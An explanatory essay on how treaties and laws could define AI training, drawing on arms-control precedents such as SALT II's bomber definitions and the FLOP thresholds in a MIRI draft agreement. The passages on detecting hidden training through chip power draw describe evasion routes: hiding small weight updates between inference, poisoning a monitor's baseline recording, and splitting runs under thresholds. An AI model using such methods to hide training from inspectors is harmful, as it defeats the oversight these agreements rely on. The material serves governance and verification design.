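# Functional definitions in arms control treaties as precedents for defining AI training

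## What an AI training agreement would have to define

A functional definition identifies a thing by what it does or can do, rather than by its product name or parts. Arms control treaties have relied on such definitions where a limited item closely resembles a permitted one. A heavy bomber and a tanker aircraft may share an airframe, and a plant that makes pesticides may look much like one that makes nerve agents. Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) raise a similar difficulty, because they would limit the training of new models but not the everyday use of existing ones, and both consist of arithmetic on the same chips.

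Singling out training is partly a practical choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a system exists that can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures.

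### Training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and these weights determine what the model produces from an input. A leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, which are set through training rather than written by engineers.

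A training run repeats one short cycle an enormous number of times. Take a model that is learning to predict text. The program sends a passage through the network, layer by layer, and the network produces a guess at the next word. This is the forward pass. The program compares the guess with the word that actually came next and expresses the error as a number, $E$. It then works back from the output to the input and calculates, for each weight, how a small change would raise or lower the error. This is the backward pass. Finally the optimiser, the part of the program that does the adjusting, moves every weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version the rule is

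$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The next passage goes in, and the cycle starts again.

Inference is the use of a model after training, and it needs only the forward pass. When someone types a question, the model produces a fragment of an answer, and the program repeats the forward pass with that fragment added until the answer is complete. The weights do not change. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) explains that a training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, and that inference lacks the last two.

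The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Training on a page of text therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing the same page in inference. But the arithmetic is mostly of the same kind, and both jobs run on the same graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. An operator can switch from one to the other by loading a different program. Rahman and Tajdari recorded training and inference across nine GPU models, from a laptop part to the largest data-centre chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp ran both on a single NVIDIA H200.

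Training and inference use the same chips, so they also use the same kind of buildings, power supply and cooling. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify one difference at large scale. A big training run links thousands of chips through very fast connections because they must keep exchanging updates, while efficient inference needs only dozens to a few hundred closely connected chips. They warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads a run over loosely connected sites, may erode this difference. Chips that handle inference well and training badly would also help distinguish the two uses, but not all of today's inference-specialised chips are bad enough at training for this.

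### The stages of a model's training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers train a model. In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and acquires a broad base of information. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. Reinforcement learning therefore involves a good deal of inference, because the model has to produce an answer before the training process can score it.

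All of these change the weights, but they use widely different amounts of computation. According to the same source, recent gains have come increasingly from the stages after pre-training and from extra computation during use. That extra computation lets a model work through a problem at greater length before it answers, while its weights stay fixed. An agreement that covered only training would not limit this way of improving performance.

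The usual measure of a training run's size is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and it rates the NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, at 989 trillion FLOP per second. One such chip at full speed would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds},$$

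or about 32 years. A thousand of them would need just under twelve days, and a little over three weeks if they achieved half their rated speed, which is a more realistic assumption. Drafters also use the chip as a yardstick for other hardware: a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents has the combined speed of 16 H100s, whatever chips are in it.

A count of FLOP does not by itself distinguish training from inference, because a chatbot with enough users will also perform $10^{24}$ operations. An agreement would still have to define which operations to count.

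### Too narrow, too broad, or impossible to check

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists requirements for legal definitions, three of which describe the drafter's problem well. A definition should not leave out cases that need regulation (under-inclusive) or cover cases that do not (over-inclusive). It should also be practicable, so that people can tell with little effort, from the information they normally have, whether a case falls under it.

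A definition of AI training could easily fail any one of these. If a treaty defined training as pre-training on text, it would miss fine-tuning and training on video. If it covered every computation that runs a neural network on an AI chip, it would count every chatbot conversation as training. A definition such as "computation intended to make a model more dangerous" might come closest to what the parties care about, but an inspector can't observe the operator's intent.

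Schuett derives the requirements from European and American law, where a court can demand documents and settle doubtful cases. Between states, the other party, often a rival, usually judges compliance, so practicability probably matters more. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying, which means determining whether the other's forces or activities lie within the agreement's bounds. Good sensors will not help much if those bounds are vague. But verification need not be perfect. The United States has in the past considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

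### The weight-change test

One candidate definition is the weight-change test, which counts a computation as training if it modifies a model's weights. The test covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but excludes ordinary use, regardless of the operator's intent or choice of algorithm.

Researchers already use a similar definition. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that a chip drew and counted a five-second stretch as training only if it held at least one complete optimiser step, which updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update causes a brief, deep dip in power, the clearest sign of training in the current. Their classifier separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before. When they hid training by placing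 small updates between long stretches of inference, a classifier unfamiliar with this disguise caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the figure to at least 98%. These results all come from one chip in a laboratory, but they give some reason to think that an inspector could detect a weight change. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had been less sure about a more direct approach, watching the stored values change in a chip's memory. They rated it as moderately feasible and wrote that it was unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be.

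Training ordinarily means changing a model's weights so that the model performs better on some objective. The test leaves out this purpose because an inspector cannot observe an aim. It therefore also covers an operator who rounds the weights to fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run, since rounding modifies them. In the other direction, some of Kimpson's training runs are awkward to classify because they discard every update, so the chip does the arithmetic of training but produces no improved model.

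An agreement would also have to define "model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the layout of the network, while a system adds further components such as an interface. The paper also reports five different accounts of an "AI model" in a single 2024 memorandum of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators have borrowed. Low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning, typically trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so whether it passes the weight-change test depends on whether the add-on is part of the model.

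### Four ways to define a regulated thing

The weight-change test defines training by a physical process. Drafters have other options, all of them familiar from daily life.

| Way of defining | Everyday example | A version for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| By name or list | A lease forbids Rottweilers and Dobermans | A list of training methods that need approval |
| By physical process | A café forbids smoking, meaning the burning of tobacco | Any computation that modifies a model's weights |
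| By capability or purpose | An airline forbids objects that could serve as weapons | Any computation meant to make a model more capable |
| By measured quantity | A road has a speed limit of 50 km/h | Any run above $10^{24}$ FLOP |

A list is the easiest definition to apply but the quickest to go out of date. A list of dog breeds, for example, omits any breed developed later. A definition by process lasts longer but can miss a substitute that has the same effect, as a definition of smoking based on burning misses electronic cigarettes. Definitions by capability or purpose cover unforeseen substitutes but invite disputes over what an object could do or what its owner meant to do with it. A measured quantity is useless until the parties define what they are measuring. Once they also agree on the instrument, it leaves little to dispute, though the exact number is always somewhat arbitrary.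 Of these, only definitions by process, capability or purpose are functional.

Treaties usually combine these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, pairs a rule about purpose with lists of chemicals. For AI, a natural combination would be to define training by a process and set a limit on it in FLOP. The limit would also exclude some of the activities that the weight-change test wrongly covers, such as rounding a model's weights. Even for a very large model, rounding takes far less computation than any threshold under discussion.

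### What inspectors may look at

A treaty's definition of training also determines what inspectors may ask to see. If the parties define training by FLOP alone, inspectors need to know how many chips there are and how long they ran. Under the weight-change test, they need evidence of what the chips were doing, and under a definition by capability, they need to examine the model itself. Each of these definitions requires more access than the last to material that states and companies guard closely. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures the code and weights of leading models will be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Numerical thresholds can limit how intrusive inspections are. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP need no approval or monitoring, while developers of larger permitted runs must give inspectors access to their training code and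 data.

Verification requires more than access to declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into checking that a state's declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. States have traditionally done much of the search for undeclared activity with national technical means (NTM), their own satellites and other remote sensors, which they can use without entering another state's territory. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon traces the legal protection of NTM to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and its companion agreement, SALT I. The SALT II treaty of 1979 relied largely on NTM, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*. It became customary for states not to interfere with each other's satellites, and sometimes to agree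 to leave weapons exposed so that the satellites could count them.

Verification by satellite works best when definitions refer to features visible from above, and data centres have few of these. Satellite images can reveal the construction of a data centre or its power lines. Scher and Thiergart think the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They note that even telling a data centre from another industrial building may be hard, and that cooling equipment is perhaps the best clue. They are more hopeful about sites with over 50,000 AI chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues extends the term "national technical means" (NTM) to cyber and signals intelligence, which might reveal more about what happens inside.

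Training and inference differ in what the chips compute, so a sensor that can tell them apart probably has to sit close to the chips. Kimpson used a probe clamped around a chip's power cable. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Installing such a probe requires the host state's consent, and the method needs a recording of only permitted work for comparison. When Kimpson mixed training into that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm.

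## How AI laws and draft agreements define training now

Even inspectors who can reliably detect training need a legal text that specifies which training to look for. Several laws and draft treaties do this, typically by setting a threshold in FLOP, but most do not define the word "training".

The most complete draft agreement is by Scher and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. It has fifteen articles, with notes explaining the reasoning behind them, and the second defines twenty terms.

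### What counts as a training run

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether through gradient-based methods or another kind of search or learning. Gradient-based methods, the usual approach, adjust the weights in small steps that reduce error. The definition also covers other ways of finding better weights, such as making random changes and keeping the ones that help. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself.

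This defines training by process and is close to the weight-change test, but the computation must optimise the weights, not merely modify them. This partly reintroduces the operator's purpose, since a change to the weights is an optimisation only if it aims at some improvement.

Prompting means getting better answers from a model by wording the request differently. The draft excludes it from a separate definition, that of "methods used to create frontier models". This term covers network architectures, training algorithms, data generation and much else, but not methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. The definition of a training run would not cover prompting even without this exclusion, because prompting does not optimise any parameters.

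The draft combines its broad definition with a whitelist of approved techniques, which a technical body maintains. Developers may use only these techniques in runs above the lowest threshold, so a new technique is prohibited in those runs until the technical body adds it to the list.

Scher and colleagues are less satisfied with their definition of AI, which they adapted from a whistleblower bill by US Senator Chuck Grassley. They say it may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. But they did not want to limit it to machine learning, because researchers might then develop other kinds of AI that the definition didn't cover.

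### Counting operations and setting the tiers

FLOPs are not all equivalent, because chips can calculate with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers and generally work faster with shorter ones. The draft therefore counts a run's operations both as performed and as converted into 16-bit equivalents. It uses the higher figure, so an operator can't lower the count by switching formats.

The monitored tier starts at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Before starting such a run, the developer must report it with an estimate of its total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve it in writing. The technical body can order a pause later if the model shows worrying capabilities. A more permissive variant of the text, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the run go ahead if the international agency has not replied within 30 days, unless the agency gives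 notice that it needs longer.

The ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would already have covered leading models when MIRI published the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had been trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP as of 2025.

Post-training, meaning any training run after a model's pre-training, has a lower cap of $10^{23}$ FLOP. The draft also treats all training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and many had publicly downloadable weights. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using these models, but they might stop large modifications. Without this rule, a developer could call further work on an old model continued pre-training and claim the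 pre-training cap, which is ten times higher.

A developer might also split one large job into several smaller runs. One note describes the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI, but the definitions refer to single runs and have no rule for adding runs together. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the approval procedure offers some protection because inspectors would see the code and data for each run, but the procedure doesn't cover smaller runs.

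Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the capabilities of the finished model. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

### A presumption in place of intent

The draft's central prohibition is on artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI whose cognitive performance so exceeds that of humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, and they cannot observe a developer's aims. Article II avoids both problems by requiring the parties to presume that a developer who breaks the limits on training without authorisation aimed to create superintelligence.

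The presumption matters because Article XII allows a state to take "Protective Actions" against anyone whose activities aim at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and supported by credible evidence. The presumption seems to let the accusing state rely on evidence of an excessive FLOP count instead of evidence of the developer's aim. If the two sides count operations differently, they could disagree about whether Protective Actions are allowed.

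### The limit of 16 H100s

To enforce a limit on training runs, states have to know where the chips are, so the draft requires them to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are in machines whose connections to each other exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and adding a third in the same building makes the whole set a covered cluster. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread a run over many small sites. *Article II* on the book's website is otherwise similar but has no memory limit.

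The number 16 follows partly from the FLOP thresholds. The H100's rating of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The notes assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

$$16 \times (2 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.58 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP per second}.$$

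The time to reach the monitored threshold is

$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

or 7.3 days. The prohibited threshold is a hundred times higher and would take two years. So an operator with the largest unmonitored cluster could carry out a run that needs approval, but would find a prohibited one slow. The limit gives much weaker protection to the cap on post-training. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips would reach $10^{23}$ FLOP in about 73 days.

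A lower limit would close more of these gaps but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that states could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even so, they say the limit might have to come down to eight chips.

The draft also defines "AI chips", mainly by purpose, as circuits designed primarily for AI computations. According to the notes, no clear line separates them from other advanced chips. A set of chips therefore needs monitoring if it exceeds the capacity limit and an operator could configure it to train or run AI, even if the chips were designed for another purpose.

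Article VII lets the technical body change how chips operate so that permitted and prohibited uses are easier to tell apart. For example, if inspectors make an operator connect the chips with slow cables, the chips can effectively only do inference, at least with 2025 algorithms. The body could also restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or arithmetic precision.

### Which treaties the draft cites

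Nearly every article in the draft has a note on precedent, but Article II has no such note. Its other notes cite no treaty for the definition of a training run. The only term they describe as borrowed from arms control is "national technical means", which the draft keeps to make comparison with older agreements easier.

The draft cites treaties with numerical caps as precedents for its FLOP thresholds. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. Scher and colleagues argue that such caps prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. This is true of the number itself, but a cap on warships also needs a definition of a warship, and the notes on these treaties do not cover how the negotiators wrote one.

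Other precedents concern declarations and inspections. The draft's register of chip clusters is modeled on the inventories exchanged under the Washington treaty and START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. START I also barred states from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, and the draft similarly discourages operators from housing AI chips with unrelated computers. Both measures are meant to keep the limited item away from things that would complicate monitoring. The notes also cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

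For Article VII, on verifying what chips do, the draft cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Under that treaty, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving former missile plants and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants. Scher and colleagues think watching a data centre from its perimeter would give some clues but not reasonable assurance. They therefore also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors, and the exchange of missile test data under START I. The draft also cites the START I exchange for Article XIII, which allows tests of new AI models. It goes further than START I by using the test results to help decide whether to change the thresholds.

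The main models for Articles VIII and IX, which restrict research, are domestic laws and scientific programmes. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated all data on making atomic weapons as restricted unless a commission decided that publication was safe. The draft cites the IAEA's Additional Protocol, under which inspectors may question the operators of nuclear sites, as a precedent for its interviews with researchers. Article X takes its rule against interfering with satellites from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its short-notice "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

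Two of the texts the draft cites define weapons or equipment by their purpose. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, as their only combat function or as one of several. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) restricts the supply of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. The draft, however, cites the protocol as an example of stopping a new technology early and the NPT as an example of a transfer embargo. It observes in its notes on chip production that AI chips are harder to monitor because their function and capabilities are difficult to tell from the outside. It leaves the exact definition of the relevant hardware to an annex.

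Scher and colleagues write that a precedent is evidence that states can put a mechanism into practice, but it does not guarantee that the mechanism will work for AI.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead gives post-training its own cap.

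The statute does not define training. The closest it comes is defining a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. An earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, did define one kind of training but never became law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model.

SB 53 is also unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. If a company uses a small amount of compute to fine-tune a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train, the sum of the two is above the threshold. The company probably doesn't become a frontier developer, though, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The reference to intention also means that the law can apply to a developer from the start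 of a run, before the count passes the threshold.

New York's law began with a broader definition. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs.

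The amendment dropped both the cost test and the rule on distillation. The wording of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost exactly and also leaves training undefined. A distilled model therefore counts only if its own training exceeds $10^{26}$ operations, however much its developer spent on the model it imitates. New York does add exemptions, including one for academic research at the state's accredited universities.

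Neither law mentions synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. Producing it can take a lot of inference compute. Since both laws list the training run and later modifications, a developer could argue that the compute used to prepare the data doesn't count. The draft by Scher and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. It names data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but its FLOP thresholds apply to training runs.

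### The European guidelines

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on who has to comply. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language or, for example, turn text into images. This test combines a measured quantity with a capability, so a weather model trained with the same amount of compute would not qualify. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

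The Act is more explicit about synthetic data than the American laws. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, counts the computation used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This definition by purpose counts some inference as part of training because of what the outputs are for.

The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) include an annex with two ways of estimating training compute. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of that speed they achieve. An architecture-based estimate starts from the model. In a standard network, each weight takes about two operations per word fragment in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which gives the rule of thumb

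$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{word fragments}.$$

A model with 100 billion weights would therefore reach $10^{24}$ FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion word fragments. The two estimates use different records, so an inspector with access to both sets of records could check one estimate against the other.

The guidelines treat the original developer and later modifiers differently. Anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, including fine-tuning after release, does not create a new model (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)). Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the Freshfields summary, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train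 the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for others.

Like the draft by Scher and colleagues, the European rule uses a compute threshold as a proxy for something that is hard to observe directly, but the European threshold is far higher. If a model took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, a company could use about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, which is 33 times the draft's cap on post-training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is deliberate, so that most fine-tuning brings no new obligations. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification.

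### The 2023 draft and the spread of thresholds

An earlier treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), used some of the same numbers. It would ban developing, possessing and using AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and require developers and users to follow safeguards above a "Danger Threshold" of $10^{21}$ FLOP. The text never defines training, but measures AI systems by the compute required to develop them. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this would miss most of the arithmetic in a run that uses numbers shorter than 32 bits. The 2025 draft closes this gap with its rule on number formats.

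The thresholds in these texts range over five orders of magnitude:

| FLOP | Text | What applies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | Miotti | Regulation and safeguards |
| $10^{22}$ | Scher and colleagues | Advance report and approval |
| $10^{23}$ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on post-training |
| $10^{23}$ | EU guidelines | Basic duties, such as complying with copyright law, if the model also passes the output test |
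| $10^{24}$ | Miotti | Ban on the system and its use |
| $10^{24}$ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on the training run |
| $10^{25}$ | EU AI Act | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| $10^{26}$ | California and New York | Transparency reports and incident reports |

The laws in force or about to take effect mainly require companies to assess risks and disclose information. The draft treaties contain the bans, and their thresholds are mostly lower than those in the laws. A loose definition of training probably does less harm in a disclosure law, where a company unsure whether it is covered can publish the document anyway, than in a treaty, where the same doubt could lead to an accusation of cheating.

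### Changing or ending a limit

A fixed FLOP threshold becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what takes $9 \times 10^{24}$ today. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. Miotti's treaty has a yearly conference to review its thresholds.

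From 2027, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions of terms such as "frontier model". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when states should relax a limit. The paper assumes a cap on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft and calls any event that would raise the cap a "relaxation condition". Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

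Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. A condition should accurately reflect whether the risk has fallen, be verifiable, preserve the signatories' sovereignty and have precedent. The first two tend to conflict. Everyone can verify that a fixed period has ended, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and developers could prepare for a burst of training as it approached. A council of experts might judge the risk more accurately, but governments could disagree with it and would have given up some control. Finke ranks accuracy first and verifiability third, behind sovereignty. Verifiability probably deserves a higher rank for a definition of training, because inspectors would have to apply the definition every day.

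The paper recommends a compromise in which the limit would hold for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would be free to respond by the time the new one opened. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its covered chip clusters before leaving.

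## SALT II: heavy bombers defined by mission and visible features

Arms control offers models for defining training, although Scher and colleagues cite none. American and Soviet negotiators used "functionally related observable differences" (FRODs) to tell nuclear bombers from other aircraft with nearly the same airframe. FRODs are visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. The phrase comes from SALT II, although writers often credit it to START, a later treaty. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

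SALT II would have limited each side to 2,400 strategic weapons, and to 2,250 from 1981. This total included heavy bombers and the launchers of intercontinental and submarine-based ballistic missiles. Within it, a lower ceiling of 1,320 would have covered launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, together with heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. The parties therefore had to settle which aircraft were heavy bombers and which of those were equipped for such missiles. They planned to check this by national technical means (NTM), including satellites, and each promised not to hide its weapons from the other's satellites.

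### Names, missions and equipment

The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the SALT II treaty and its accompanying statements. Article II(3) defines heavy bombers, starting with a list of current types: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, which the Americans called the Bear and the Bison. Because the treaty named these aircraft, nobody had to judge their capabilities to classify them.

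The next clause adds future types of bombers that can carry out a heavy bomber's mission in a manner "similar or superior" to that of the listed ones. This defines bombers by capability, but the treaty sets no minimum range or payload and instead uses the listed aircraft as the standard. The parties left the criteria for comparison to be settled later in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled compliance questions.

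The third clause covers any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km. The bomber's own range does not matter, because a short-range bomber could release a long-range missile far from its target. A fourth clause covers any type of bomber equipped for ballistic missiles with a range over 600 km, which neither side had.

The treaty also defines a "bomber" as an aeroplane of a type "initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles". The test is the original design rather than the present use, so a tanker on a bomber's airframe counts as a bomber to begin with, and an airliner does not. This definition alone would have left a loophole for putting missiles on airliners, so Article VIII forbids the parties to convert other aircraft into heavy bombers or long-range cruise missile carriers. Each side could still use up to sixteen aeroplanes for missile tests,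 but the converted ones needed functionally related observable differences (FRODs) to distinguish them from ordinary aircraft of the same type.

American officials had earlier considered a simpler method, letting each side designate some of its own aircraft as heavy bombers. A 1975 options paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library gives the example of the C-5A, a transport that might have carried intercontinental missiles. This method avoids arguments about what an aircraft can do, but it covers only the aircraft that the owner chooses to designate.

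### How an aircraft escapes the count

Carter and Brezhnev also signed agreed statements on how to read the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) prints them beneath the articles they explain. The Fourth Agreed Statement begins with the rule that every bomber of a heavy bomber type counts as a heavy bomber. An aircraft with a Bison's airframe therefore counts from the start, and the other side does not have to show that it has ever carried a bomb.

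The owner can exclude an aeroplane of a heavy bomber type from the count only if it has functionally related observable differences (FRODs) that indicate it cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber. A difference qualifies only if it is an observable feature of the aeroplane, indicates whether the aeroplane can perform that mission, and can be verified by the other side's national technical means, such as satellites. A painted stripe would fail because it has no bearing on the mission. Cutting the wires that release the bombs would disable the aircraft, at least temporarily, but the cut would not be visible in satellite photographs. Permanently closing the bomb bay might meet all three conditions if the change showed up in photographs.

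The statement treats the other two missions the same way. An aeroplane of a type equipped for long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles counts as a carrier of those missiles unless FRODs indicate that it cannot perform that mission.

An aircraft that looks like a bomber therefore counts as one even if it is harmless. The definition is deliberately over-inclusive. Any doubt disadvantages the owner, who can remove it by altering the aircraft, rather than the rival, who can only look from a distance. *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards* calls this principle "look alike, count alike" and explains that it helps resolve ambiguities in verification. The presumption of intent in the draft by Scher and colleagues works similarly, but a developer who has exceeded the FLOP limit cannot rebut it with anything like a visible alteration.

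Under the treaty, a converted bomber becomes subject to the limits on cruise missile carriers when it leaves the shop or plant where it was converted. A satellite may see the aircraft on the tarmac, but the conversion itself happens under a roof. The parties agreed that procedures for removing a converted bomber from the count would also depend on FRODs. START later developed much more detailed conversion procedures.

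### A weaker test for existing bombers

The Fourth Agreed Statement makes an exception for the four types on the original list. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to be distinguishable by "externally observable differences" from the B-52s that carried them. These differences did not have to relate to the mission or show that the plane was unable to carry the missiles.

The treaty gives no reason for this concession, but its figures suggest one. On the day of signing, the United States declared 550 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads, 496 for submarine-based ones, and 573 heavy bombers, of which three were equipped for long-range cruise missiles. If a few converted B-52s had brought the whole bomber force under the lower ceiling, the American total would have been

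$$550 + 496 + 573 = 1{,}619,$$

or 299 above the limit of 1,320. The United States therefore needed some way to convert part of its fleet without having to count the rest.

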